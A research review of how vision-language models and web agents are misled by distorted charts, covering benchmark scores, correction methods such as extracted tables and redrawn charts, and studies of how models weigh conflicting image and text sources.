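### Which distortions do the most harm

Mahbub and colleagues tested ten models on VisDeception, and the table gives the Deception Scores of five. A score of 1 means that the misleading chart moved answers an average of one option further from the truth.

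| Distortion | GPT-4o | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted axis | 1.97 | 2.19 | 0.18 | 2.09 | 2.11 |
| Unsuitable encoding | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 1.58 | 1.80 |
| Bubble size | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Colour scale | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Truncated axis | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Dual axis | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
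| 3D projection | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.05 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| Aspect ratio | 0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| All eight | 0.502 | 0.422 | 0.099 | 0.638 | 0.621 |

Inverted axes did by far the most harm. Eight of the ten models scored between 1.97 and 2.61 on them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.39) scored well below that. Inverted axes account for about half of GPT-4o's overall score.

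The answer scale partly explains the size of the effect. If the data show a moderate increase, the correct answer is option 6. A model that reads the inverted line as drawn chooses option 2, a moderate decrease, and its error grows by four. Truncation exaggerates a difference without reversing it, so it tends to shift the answer by fewer options. GPT-4o's average of 1.97 is consistent with misreading about half of the inverted charts this way and reading the rest correctly.

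Gemini 2.5 Pro's low score fits the 2025 study. Inverted axes significantly changed the answers of all ten models tested in that study, but Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the inversion on 79 of 100 charts, while the open models never did.

The two studies found different effects from changing a chart's aspect ratio, which makes its slopes steeper or flatter. The change significantly affected nine of the ten models in 2025, but only GPT-4o in 2026, and only slightly. The studies tested different sets of models, but both included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were both clearly affected in 2025. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the newer study's answer options define a moderate rise as one that covers 25% to 75% of the axis range, and stretching the chart does not change that fraction.

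Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. The Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters had overall Deception Scores of 0.251, 0.561, 0.638 and 0.621. The smallest appears to be the most robust, but on dual and truncated axes it scored exactly zero with no test statistic reported, which would happen if it gave the same answer to both charts in every pair. A model that picks the same option whatever the chart shows gets a perfect Deception Score of zero, so the score is only informative for models that can read the faithful charts.

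Significance tests and the Deception Score can also lead to different conclusions. Unsuitable encoding raised GPT-4o's error by half an option on average, but the shift in its answers was not significant (p = 0.47). The test detects consistent movement up or down the scale. If a distortion makes some answers too high and others too low, the shifts partly cancel in the test, but the Deception Score counts them all as errors.

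### Where models and people are fooled differently

Models do much worse than people on some misleaders and better on others. In Tonglet and colleagues' first experiment, the models answered 7.4% of the questions on area encoding correctly, compared with 91.5% for people. On dual axes, the models scored 35.5% and people 16.1%. These comparisons rest on only five charts with area encoding and eight with dual axes, and the people did not always see the same set as the models. Still, they suggest that studies of human readers can't be used to predict which charts will mislead a model.

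Three-dimensional charts gave mixed results. People and models both struggled with them in the first experiment, but the 3D pie chart in the second had no significant effect on the models' ratings, and 3D projection barely changed their answers in VisDeception. The task may matter. Most of the 3D questions in the first experiment required the model to put several items in order, so one misjudged item made the whole answer wrong. In VisDeception, the model compares segments of pie and doughnut charts.

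Tonglet and colleagues also checked whether InternVL2.5-8B could copy the values from misleading charts into a table. The model produced a correct table for 81% of the charts with truncated axes, but for only 15% of those with inverted axes, 8% of those with 3D effects and none of those with dual axes. These results suggest that models fail on different kinds of misleading chart for different reasons.

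Models often misread the values in inverted, 3D and dual-axis charts. They can usually read the values in charts with truncated axes, yet the 19 models averaged only 25.1% on questions about such charts. The bars seem to influence the answer even when the model can read the correct numbers. This is closer to override than the other cases, although a model that can extract the values when asked for a table may not do so when it answers a question directly. Accuracy on misleading charts rose for several models when a language model answered from the extracted table without seeing the image.

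### Newer models

Models from late 2025 read ordinary charts very well. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) rewrote the VLAT questions and drew new charts for them, so the models could not rely on answers seen in training. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 79.9% correctly, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.1% and Gemini 3 Flash 93.7%. Claude did better than the general public on 40 of the 53 questions, and the other two did so on 47.

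The same three models did poorly when Seto and colleagues gave them misleading charts and a list of misleaders with definitions, and asked which misleaders were present. Naming a flaw is a different task from answering correctly despite it, so this result alone does not show that the charts would have led the models to answer incorrectly.

Li, Han and colleagues (October 2026) give more direct evidence in *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*. They tested 13 models as web agents, which operate a browser on a user's behalf. The agent opens a page with a chart, decides what the chart implies and submits a form, for instance to send a region for priority review. Each of the 140 tasks has two versions that differ only in the chart. The choices include the correct action, the action the misleading chart suggests and an irrelevant one.

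| Model | Success with faithful charts | Success with misleading charts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.0% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 83.6% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.9% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.1% | 45.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.7% | 45.0% |
| Mean of 13 models | 77.4% | 43.2% |

Skill with faithful charts did not predict resistance to misleading ones. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest success rate on the faithful versions and Claude Haiku 4.5 the lowest, but they did equally well on the misleading versions. Across the 13 models, the correlation between success on faithful charts and the share of those successes repeated on the misleading versions was −0.07.

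In 689 cases, an agent succeeded with the faithful chart and failed with the misleading one. It took the action that the misleader suggested in 616 of these (89.4%), chose an irrelevant action in 25 and ran out of steps in 48. The small number of irrelevant actions suggests that the distorted charts did more than confuse the agents. Random variation between runs cannot explain the failures, because the success rates imply that agents failed with the faithful chart and succeeded with the misleading one in only about 67 cases.

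Some of this loss has causes other than distorted shapes. Misleading annotations account for 34 of the 140 tasks and cherry-picked data for 26. An agent that relies on a false caption is using text over the plotted values, which is nearly the opposite of following the shapes. A chart with cherry-picked data may leave out what the agent needs. The average drop of 34 points therefore describes misleading charts in general and isn't directly comparable with results on axes and bubbles.

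In one recorded run, an agent, Claude Opus 4.7, caught the distortion before submitting its answer. The task was to find a city's largest source of water. The chart drew groundwater as the tallest bar, but the printed values were 29.8% for groundwater and 41.2% for surface water. The agent first selected groundwater, citing the tallest bar. At the next step it listed the two percentages, switched to surface water and submitted the correct answer.

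Telling agents to make this kind of check helped only a little. Li, Han and colleagues gave six models a general warning that the chart might mislead and told them to verify its axes, scales, labels and values. The models' average success with misleading charts rose from 40.8% to 45.6%, compared with 76.4% with faithful charts.

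## Giving the model a table alongside a misleading chart

In the water-supply task, Claude Opus 4.7 corrected its answer after listing the two printed percentages. A distorted chart might therefore mislead a model less if the prompt also gave the chart's numbers as text. Tonglet and colleagues found that adding a table barely helped, but replacing the chart with the table raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points. They conclude that the models favour the chart over the table. Their results fit that conclusion, but other explanations are possible because many of the tables were wrong and a different model answered from them.

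### Six corrections

The experiment used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. All three had done slightly worse than random guessing on the 143 questions about misleading charts. None of the six corrections requires further training:

- **Warning:** the prompt describes the chart's flaw, for example that an axis runs in an unusual direction.
- **Axes:** the model first writes out the axis labels and tick values, then answers from the chart and this text.
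- **Table:** the model first writes out the chart's data as a table, then answers from the chart and the table.
- **Table and axes:** the model answers from the chart and both texts.
- **Table alone:** the extracted table goes to Qwen2.5-7B, a text-only language model that never sees the chart. This is table-based question answering.
- **Redrawn chart:** Qwen2.5-7B writes code that plots the extracted table, and the vision-language model answers from the new picture. If the code fails, it gets the original chart.

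When the prompt includes both the chart and the table, it describes the table as "the values represented in the chart". It has no instruction about which to trust if they disagree, and it calls for only the final answer, so the model has no room to compare them in writing.

These are the percentages of correct answers on misleading charts:

| Input | Qwen2VL-7B | Ovis1.6-9B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
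| Chart only | 22.4 | 24.5 | 23.8 |
| Chart and warning | 23.1 | 29.4 | 24.5 |
| Chart and axes | 21.7 | 28.0 | 23.8 |
| Chart and table | 28.0 | 21.0 | 25.9 |
| Chart, table and axes | 28.0 | 23.8 | 25.2 |
| Table alone | 42.0 | 39.9 | 44.1 |
| Redrawn chart | 32.2 | 39.2 | 25.9 |

(InternVL2.5-8B scored 24.5% with the chart only in the earlier experiment, a difference of one question.)

With the table added to the misleading chart, Qwen2VL-7B answered eight more questions correctly and InternVL2.5-8B three more, while Ovis1.6-9B answered five fewer. Neither gain was statistically significant. Giving the models only the table improved accuracy significantly for all three, and redrawing the chart did so for two. Warning the models about the chart's flaw had little effect, even though Tonglet and colleagues took the description of the flaw from the dataset's labels. In practice, someone would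 first have to detect the flaw.

### The cost on ordinary charts

Someone who doesn't know which charts are misleading would have to apply a correction to all of them. On the 124 questions about ordinary charts, the results were:

| Input | Qwen2VL-7B | Ovis1.6-9B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart only | 48.4 | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Chart and table | 50.0 | 46.8 | 50.8 |
| Table alone | 41.1 | 47.6 | 52.4 |
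| Redrawn chart | 46.0 | 53.2 | 52.4 |

Using the table alone lowered accuracy on ordinary charts by 5 to 9 points, because extraction lost information or introduced wrong values. Qwen2VL-7B gained 19.6 points on misleading charts and lost 7.3 on ordinary ones, so the method improves its overall accuracy only if more than about 27% of the charts are misleading (7.3 / (7.3 + 19.6)). The threshold is 37% for Ovis1.6-9B and 19% for InternVL2.5-8B. Asking the text-only model to reason step by step removed most of the loss on ordinary charts for Qwen2VL-7B and turned it into a gain for InternVL2.5-8B.

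Redrawing caused no significant loss on ordinary charts, but it often failed to produce a correct chart. In a sample of 30 misleading charts, it produced the right kind of chart with the right values in 11 to 13 cases, depending on the model. The most common failure was a suitable chart with wrong values carried over from the table. *VisAudit* (2026), which tests more recent AI agents on diagnosing and fixing charts, concludes that they are still far from reliable when they work on their own.

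### Do the models favour the picture?

The extracted table helped when it replaced the chart but not when the model received both. Tonglet and colleagues infer a bias towards the image from this gap between two rows of the first table.

The correction with extracted axes gives some further support. The models copied the axes correctly for 20 to 25 of 30 sampled charts, but in at least half of the sample they did so and still answered wrongly. They often seemed to ignore the extracted text. But axis labels don't contain the answer, since the model still has to read the bars or lines against them, and they don't help with distortions such as 3D effects.

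Redrawing the chart provides a better comparison, because the same vision-language model answers in both cases. Ovis1.6-9B scored 21.0% with the original chart and the extracted table, and 39.2% with a new chart drawn from that table. Both the table and the new chart came from the same extraction step, so the misleading chart probably lowered the first score. The evidence from the other two models is much weaker, since Qwen2VL-7B rose only from 28.0% to 32.2% and InternVL2.5-8B scored 25.9% both times.

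The results for ordinary charts suggest that Ovis1.6-9B doesn't simply favor the image over the table. Adding the table lowered its accuracy on these charts from 56.5% to 46.8%, a net loss of 12 questions. Its score would have stayed about the same if it had ignored the table, so the table affected its answers, either through wrong values or by adding material to the prompt.

### Tables that repeat the chart's mistake

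A model can only use a table to correct a chart if the table is right. InternVL2.5-8B's tables were usually wrong for inverted, 3D and dual-axis charts. Tonglet and colleagues' full results cover the ten most common misleaders:

| Misleader | Charts | Correct tables |
|---|---|---|
| Printed values that don't match the drawn sizes | 7 | 86% |
| Truncated axis | 21 | 81% |
| Cherry-picked data | 6 | 67% |
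| Uneven tick intervals | 12 | 50% |
| Unsuitable axis range | 15 | 47% |
| Unsuitable aggregation | 8 | 38% |
| Unsuitable item order | 9 | 33% |
| Inverted axis | 26 | 15% |
| 3D effects | 12 | 8% |
| Dual axis | 8 | 0% |

These percentages imply that 51 of the 124 tables (41%) were correct. Extraction worked best when the values were printed on the chart or the model only had to follow the top of a bar across to the axis. On one dual-axis chart, the model read both lines against the left axis, then switched to the right axis for 2022.

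An extracted table can also repeat the misreading it is supposed to correct. Suppose a chart has zero at the top of its vertical axis and 100 at the bottom, and the data rise from 30 to 70, so the line slopes downwards. A model that assumes zero is at the bottom will read the first point as 70 and the last as 30, and put those numbers in its table. The table and the picture then both suggest a fall, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the model favours one over the other.

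Tonglet and colleagues also compared the tables that the models extracted from misleading and ordinary charts of the same data. The two tables matched exactly in only 4 of 56 pairs, and partly in another 13 or 14.

### A different model answered from the table

Faulty tables can explain why adding them to the prompt didn't help, but not why the same tables worked better alone. One possible reason is that the model also changed. The vision-language model answered from the chart and table together, while Qwen2.5-7B answered from the table alone, so some of the gain may come from Qwen2.5-7B being better at answering questions from tables.

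On misleading charts, the scores depended little on which model had extracted the table. Tonglet and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B tables from seven models, including two small systems built for chart extraction, DePlot and MatCha, and Qwen's accuracy on these charts was always between 39.9% and 46.2%. On ordinary charts it varied much more, from 37.9% with MatCha's tables to 61.4% with GPT-5-mini's.

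GPT-5-mini answered 53.2% of the questions about misleading charts correctly from the charts themselves. When Qwen2.5-7B answered from GPT-5-mini's tables instead, accuracy fell by 9.1 points on misleading charts and by 20.1 points on ordinary ones. Tonglet and colleagues attribute this to Qwen2.5-7B's weaker reasoning. If they are right, the method can look harmful or useful depending on how strong the answering model is.

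Some correct answers also came from incorrect tables. In a sample of 30 misleading charts, the text-only Qwen2.5-7B gave 39 correct answers using the three models' tables, 14 of them from faulty tables. This typically happened when the right choice was "not enough information". Qwen2.5-7B chose it because the table had missing or wrong values, not because it recognized what was wrong with the chart. Only 7 of DePlot's 30 tables were correct, yet its overall accuracy of 44.1% tied with InternVL2.5-8B's. A faulty table can still be useful, though, because some questions require only the general trend.

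*Navigating the Mirage* applies the same two corrections to a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and separates errors that follow the misleader from other errors. These are the percentages for 305 questions about misleading charts:

| Input | Correct | Misled by the chart | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart only | 45.6 | 40.0 | 14.4 |
| Table alone | 49.2 | 29.5 | 21.3 |
| Redrawn chart | 44.3 | 35.4 | 20.3 |

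Giving the model only the table reduced the errors that the misleader suggests by about 10 points but increased other errors by 7. The net gain of 3.6 points is hard to interpret, because the paper also reports a chart-only score of 52.1% for the same model and test set. The shift between the two kinds of error is probably more informative. Without the chart, the model was misled less often but also lacked information it needed.

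### Splitting the task

The table-alone method also splits the work into two steps, which can help even when the chart is not misleading. In *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on ordinary charts with questions that require comparing, adding or subtracting two values. When each model first extracted the two values and then answered from its own values in a separate call without the image, accuracy was 11.6 to 25.0 points higher than when it answered directly from the chart.

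The model often answered incorrectly when asked directly, even though it could do both parts of the task separately. It could read two bars as 37 and 52, and add 37 and 52 when given the numbers, but still give the wrong sum when asked directly. Such cases made up 40% to 76% of the errors in direct answers.

These gains are about as large as those Tonglet and colleagues found on misleading charts, so splitting the task could in principle explain much of their result. However, their method lowered accuracy on ordinary charts, where Wang and colleagues found large gains. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they asked for the whole table without showing the model the question, which leaves more room for extraction errors. Still, if splitting the task were the whole explanation, we would expect it to help somewhat on their ordinary charts too. This suggests that their gains also depended on something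 specific to misleading charts, perhaps the distorted shapes or the questions whose correct answer was "not enough information".

As with the added table, Wang and colleagues found little benefit when they asked Qwen3.5-9B to write down the values before answering with the chart still in view. It scored 66.7%, compared with 65.7% for direct answers, while the separate call without the image reached 90.6%. These charts had no misleader, so a model can fail to benefit from written values even when the chart isn't deceptive. After fine-tuning on examples that state the values first, the model scored 95.0% with the chart in view, which shows that a model can use the numbers well even with an image in the prompt.

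### Keeping the chart and adding its structure

Mahbub and colleagues developed a correction method that keeps the original chart. In the first stage, a model describes the chart in a structured text format based on Vega-Lite, a language for specifying charts. The description includes the data values, the chart type, the direction and range of each axis, and whether the chart is drawn in two or three dimensions. It also has an optional field for warnings, but the prompt doesn't mention deception or list any misleaders. In the second stage, the model answers the question using both the chart and the description.

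This is similar to the chart, table and axes condition that failed for Tonglet and colleagues, but here it reduced the Deception Score (the average extra error on misleading charts) for eight of ten models. The table lists results for seven of the ten.

| Model | Chart only | Chart and description |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.502 | 0.255 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.422 | 0.228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.099 | 0.024 |
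| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.109 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.251 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.638 | 0.513 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.621 | 0.365 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by 76%, but it started low, so the improvement was less than a tenth of an answer option per chart. GPT-4o's score fell by about a quarter of an option.

Inverted axes remained the hardest problem. The description lowered GPT-4o's score on them from 1.97 to 1.35 and Qwen3-VL-32B's from 2.11 to 0.95, so the average extra error was still about one option or more. On truncated axes, GPT-4o improved from 0.38 to 0.22, while Qwen3-VL-32B got worse, from 0.15 to 0.30.

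The Deception Score can also fall without any improvement on misleading charts. Suppose the correct option is 3 and a model chooses 3 on the faithful chart and 5 on the misleading one, so the extra error is 2. If the added description makes it choose 4 on the faithful chart and still 5 on the misleading one, the extra error falls to 1 only because the model did worse on the faithful chart. A lower score therefore indicates improvement only if accuracy on faithful charts has not dropped.

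Mahbub and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 misleading charts to find out why the method failed for some models. They found two recurring problems.

Sometimes the first stage detected the flaw but the second stage ignored it. On one chart with an inverted axis, both models noted the inversion in their descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then correctly concluded that the values were rising, while Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the downward slope. Flash's error is close to override, because its prompt contained a correct description of the axis and it still drew its conclusion from the shape of the line.

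In other cases, the description itself was wrong. On a chart with a truncated axis, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected the truncation but reconstructed the wrong value for the Russian Federation, then used it in its reasoning. The error arose in extracting the data, as with the faulty tables in the earlier experiment, so it isn't evidence that the model gave the image more weight.

*Navigating the Mirage* also finds that visual information can help. Its method first checks enlarged crops of the title, legend and axes for flaws, without access to the question. It then combines this diagnosis with text extracted from the chart by a separate tool. Without any training, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 60.7% this way, compared with 46.9% from the extracted text alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 70.5% with the ordinary prompt to 81.3% with the full method. The picture can show whether a number is a data label or an axis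 tick when the extracted text doesn't make this clear.

Removing the picture is therefore not the only way to reduce the harm, but none of these methods gives the model numbers known to be right.

### An experiment with the true table

A direct test would ask one vision-language model the same questions under three conditions: with the true data table alone, with the table and the misleading chart, and with the table and a faithful chart. If the misleading chart lowered accuracy more than the faithful one did, the distortion would be overriding correct data. If accuracy stayed high, the added tables would seem to have failed mostly because of bad extraction. The questions would have to be answerable from the table, which excludes many questions about cherry-picked or missing data.

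As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have run this comparison on distorted charts, although the materials exist. VisDeception has a data table for each pair of charts, and *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* provides the data for each question.

The experiment by Li and colleagues comes close to testing this, but their wrong charts plotted different data. In *Format Matters*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2025) used true tables and faithful charts. They asked 12 open models whether a table, a chart of the same data, or both together supported or refuted scientific claims. The results below show four models' F1 scores on 152 claims, averaged over the two verdicts, where 100 is perfect.

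| Model | Table alone | Chart alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 61.4 | 33.3 | 42.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 90.4 | 80.0 | 82.7 |
| InternVL3-38B | 90.1 | 86.2 | 94.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 92.1 | 90.1 | 94.7 |

Six of the 12 models did better with the table alone, and the other six did better with both the table and the chart. The largest Qwen and InternVL models were among those the chart helped. LLaVA-v1.6-34B apparently couldn't use the charts at all, since its score of 33.3 with the chart alone is what a model gets by giving every claim the same verdict. Even so, adding the chart to the table lowered its score by almost 19 points.

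InternVL3-8B, a successor to one of the models that Tonglet and colleagues tested, lost 7.7 points when Ho and colleagues added a chart that agreed with the table. For models of this size, some of the harm may come from processing any chart, misleading or not.

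## How legibility and certainty decide which source is followed

Models often read one source more accurately than another. For example, InternVL3-8B judged scientific claims better from a table than from a chart of the same data. When two sources disagree and nothing shows which is correct, it seems reasonable to lean towards the one that is easier to read. Statisticians have an exact version of this rule for noisy measurements, and it is a useful standard for judging how models choose.

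### Weighting each source by its precision

Suppose two measurements of the same quantity, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are each right on average but have random errors with variances σ₁² and σ₂². (The variance is the average squared error.) The weighted average with the smallest variance gives each measurement a weight proportional to the inverse of its variance:

estimate = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *w*₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) and *w*₂ = 1 − *w*₁

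Say a reader estimates a value as 60 from a chart, with a typical error of 2, and as 50 from a smudged printout, with a typical error of 4. The variances are 4 and 16, so the chart gets a weight of 0.8 and the printout 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58, and its variance is 3.2, lower than either source's.

People combine sight and touch in much this way. Ernst and Banks (2002) had volunteers judge the height of a ridge, about 55 mm, that they could both see and feel. The apparatus could make the visible and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm and add noise to the picture. People could detect height differences of about 8.5% by touch alone, compared with 4% by sight alone without noise and 20% with the most noise. From these thresholds, the formula gives sight a weight of about 0.82 in the clear picture and 0.15 in the noisiest one. As the noise increased, people's judgements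 shifted from sight towards touch roughly as the formula predicts.

The formula gives the best estimate only if each source is right on average and their errors are independent. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs*, a later study of the same kind, lists both among its assumptions. A chart of the wrong data violates the first. Suppose the table shows the true value, 40, and the model reads it with a typical error of 4. The wrong chart shows 60, and the model reads it with a typical error of 2. The formula still gives the chart a weight of 0.8, so the estimate is about 56. That is 16 too high, whereas the table alone would typically have been off by 4.

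When two sources disagree widely, it usually makes more sense to discard one than to average them. Ernst and Banks suggest that people may do this, but the heights in their experiment never differed by more than 11%, so it could not test the idea. With three sources, the one that disagrees with the other two is the natural one to doubt. With only a chart and a table, a large disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which source to discard.

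### Certainty about each source, plus a preference

For many questions, a model can't average two conflicting sources. If a picture shows a red square and the text calls it blue, the model has to pick a colour. *When Modalities Conflict* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the choice depends on how uncertain the model is about each source on its own, and on an inherent preference for images or text that shows when the two uncertainties are equal.

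They measure uncertainty by entropy. The model gets the question with only one source, and assigns a probability *p* to every token it could give as its answer. The entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads. A model that gives "red" 90% and "orange" 10% has an entropy of 0.33, and an even split between them has an entropy of 0.69. Zhang and colleagues compute this once for the text and once for the image, then combine the results into a relative uncertainty:

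Δ*H* = 2(*H*ₜₑₓₜ − *H*ᵢₘₐ₉ₑ) / (*H*ₜₑₓₜ + *H*ᵢₘₐ₉ₑ)

Δ*H* runs from −2 to 2 and is negative when the model is more certain about the text than about the image. If the text has an entropy of 0.33 and the image 0.69, Δ*H* is about −0.7.

To vary the two uncertainties separately, Zhang and colleagues drew 400 sets of pictures of coloured shapes. Each set has 14 pictures, ranging from one large shape to a small target among 70 others. The accompanying text always gives the target a different colour from the picture, either directly (the square is blue), through another shape (the square matches a pentagon, and the pentagon is blue), or through outside knowledge (the square has the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings). Entropy rose with difficulty as intended. For one LLaVA model, it rose from about 0.25 on the easiest pictures to over 1.5 on the hardest.

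The experiment tested six models from the LLaVA and Qwen families, using only conflicts in which the model could answer correctly from each source alone. The LLaVA models mostly followed the text, while the Qwen models followed the image more often. But when Zhang and colleagues plotted how often each model followed the text against its relative uncertainty, all six curves had the same shape. The more uncertain a model was about the text compared with the image, the less often it followed the text. The curves also fell steadily on a set of three-dimensional objects and on four tasks from another benchmark.

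The curves differed in where they crossed 50%. Zhang and colleagues call this point the balance point and treat it as the model's inherent preference. It was below zero for the Qwen models, so they could follow the image even when they were somewhat more certain about the text. For the LLaVA models, it was near zero or above. At a balance point of −0.5, for example, the text's entropy would have to drop to 60% of the image's before the model was equally likely to follow either.

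The raw percentage of answers that follow a source reflects both how well the model reads that source and how much it prefers it. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL, yet its balance point was closer to zero. It read these particular images well, so the image was the easier source in more of the conflicts. Similarly, a high share of chart-following answers may only mean that the charts were easy to read.

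"Inherent" may be too strong a word, though. The balance points moved considerably from one dataset to another, so they describe how a model behaves on a certain kind of material rather than in general. Zhang and colleagues also varied entropy only indirectly, by changing the difficulty of the sources, and a picture with 70 shapes differs from a picture with one in other ways besides how certain the model is about it.

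### Formulas against plots

In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka (2025) tested five models on material closer to charts. Three of their five tasks are mathematical and pair a formula or matrix with a plot or a drawing of a network. They altered the text so that it supports a different answer from the image. In one task, the model has to find the roots of a polynomial, the points where its curve crosses zero. The researchers changed one root in the formula and left the plot as it was.

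The models strongly favoured the formula for straight lines, but relied increasingly on the plot from degree two upwards. The plots mark the roots in red, so reading them off is almost as easy at degree four as at degree one, while solving the equation becomes much harder. The same shift appeared when the models had to tell whether two points in a network were connected. They tended to follow the matrix when there were few links, but most models relied entirely on the drawing when there were 32 or more. This might also help explain why models could follow a scatterplot of a straight line instead of a curve that is hard to find in a shuffled list of numbers.

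Pezeshkpour and colleagues summarise each result as the share of answers that follow the image minus the share that follow the text. This difference ranged from +56.8 to −74.4 percentage points across models and tasks. When finding polynomial roots, the models favoured the source they did better with. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini found nearly all the roots from the plot and fewer than 40% from the formula, and both favoured the plot. Qwen2-72B and Llama 3.2 did poorly with either source but slightly better with the formula, which they favoured.

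Over all five tasks, the fit is much worse. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| Task | Accuracy, text alone | Accuracy, image alone | Image-following minus text-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connections in a network | 92.9% | 96.0% | +52.3 |
| Convex or concave function | 94.1% | 92.5% | −65.2 |
| Roots of a polynomial | 34.7% | 98.8% | +42.3 |
| School science | 92.9% | 84.8% | +19.1 |
| Positions of objects in photos | 98.8% | 67.7% | +6.9 |

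GPT-4o was about equally accurate with images and text in the first two tasks, but it strongly favoured the image in one and the text in the other. It was more accurate with text in three tasks but favoured text in only one of them.

Accuracy is a coarser measure than entropy because a model can be equally accurate with two sources while being much more certain about one. Pezeshkpour and colleagues asked the models which source would be easier to use, but did not measure entropy. The stronger models usually named the source they had followed. Weaker models often based their replies on the general task description rather than the specific example. Perceived ease therefore seems to explain part of the choice, but the strong tendency to follow text on convexity problems may have another cause, such as how often that kind of formula appears in training data.

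### Damaging the chart or the report

In *Which Source Wins?*, Ghosh and colleagues varied legibility directly, using all 229 conflicts between charts and reports in their benchmark, ChartQA-Conflict. In one example, the chart gives California's 2019 poverty rate as 11.8% and the report gives 14.8%. Where possible, they picked a false figure that appears nowhere in the chart, so that a model could not reach it by misreading another bar. They left out questions about colour or position, such as the value of the rightmost bar. The chart and the report alternate as "Source A", which always comes first, and "Source B", to balance out any effect of order.

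For each conflict, Ghosh and colleagues damaged one source in steps and left the other clean:

| Level | Chart | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | unchanged | unchanged |
| Light | slight blur | about 8% of characters damaged |
| Moderate | more blur, some pixel noise | about 18% damaged |
| Heavy | strong blur, more noise, weaker contrast | about 35% damaged |

A damaged character either disappears or turns into a random letter or digit. At the heavy level, a four-character number such as "14.8" stays intact about 18% of the time (0.65⁴), so most reports no longer contain a readable answer.

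**The preference margin.** Many models follow the same source almost every time, and counting their answers then reveals little about gradual changes. Ghosh and colleagues therefore also look at how probable the model finds each of the two answers. If *a*ₜ is the report's answer, *a*ᵢ the chart's answer and *c* the prompt, the preference margin is

*m* = log *p*(*a*ₜ | *c*) / |*a*ₜ| − log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *c*) / |*a*ᵢ|

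where |*a*| is the number of tokens in an answer. Dividing by length keeps a longer answer from losing just because it has more tokens to multiply. A positive margin favours the report and a negative one the chart. Suppose a model splits "14.8" and "11.8" into four tokens each and gives them total log-probabilities of −10 and −2. The margin is −2.5 − (−0.5) = −2, in favour of the chart.

Two shifts describe how the model responds to damage. *R*ᵢ is how far the margin moves towards the report when the chart goes from clean to heavily damaged. *R*ₜ is how far it moves towards the chart when the report goes from clean to heavily damaged. The asymmetry is the difference between them, *A* = *R*ₜ − *R*ᵢ. If heavy blur moves the margin in the example from −2 to +1, *R*ᵢ is 3. If damage to the report moves it from −2 to −3.5, *R*ₜ is 1.5. *A* is then −1.5, and a negative value means that damaging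 the chart had the larger effect.

Ghosh and colleagues created conflicting inputs from two sets of school arithmetic problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. Each prompt contained one problem as text and a different one as an image of text, so the model's answer showed which problem it had solved.

The table gives the median results for six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

| Model | *R*ᵢ, charts | *R*ₜ, charts | *A*, charts | *A*, GSM8K | *A*, SVAMP |
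|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 2.96 | 1.69 | −1.221 | +1.107 | +1.385 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3.24 | 1.78 | −1.362 | +0.059 | −0.731 |
| Idefics3-8B | 7.38 | 4.48 | −2.175 | +3.877 | +6.000 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 2.75 | 1.51 | −1.156 | +1.950 | +3.524 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 1.98 | 1.59 | −0.280 | +0.616 | +1.234 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 3.45 | 2.56 | −0.963 | +1.310 | +3.548 |

(*A* is the median of the differences within each conflict, so it need not equal the difference between the two medians.)

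All the shifts on charts are positive, so every model moved away from whichever source became harder to read, as it should under the weighting rule. But all six moved further when the chart was the damaged source. On arithmetic, five of the six instead responded more to damaged text. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was the exception, with an asymmetry close to zero on GSM8K and negative on SVAMP.

### Two checks on the reversal

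Blur might destroy more information than missing characters do, so Ghosh and colleagues gave each model the damaged source alone, measured how much accuracy the model lost, and calculated the shift in the margin per unit of lost accuracy. The asymmetry remained negative on charts for all six models and positive on arithmetic for the same five. The adjustment is rough because each estimate uses only three levels of damage.

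The reversal also occurs without the charts' bars and axes. Ghosh and colleagues replaced each chart with a picture of its data table, keeping the canvas size and blur the same, and the asymmetry was again negative for all six models, from −0.386 to −2.003. The bars and axes therefore don't explain why the models react so strongly to damage.

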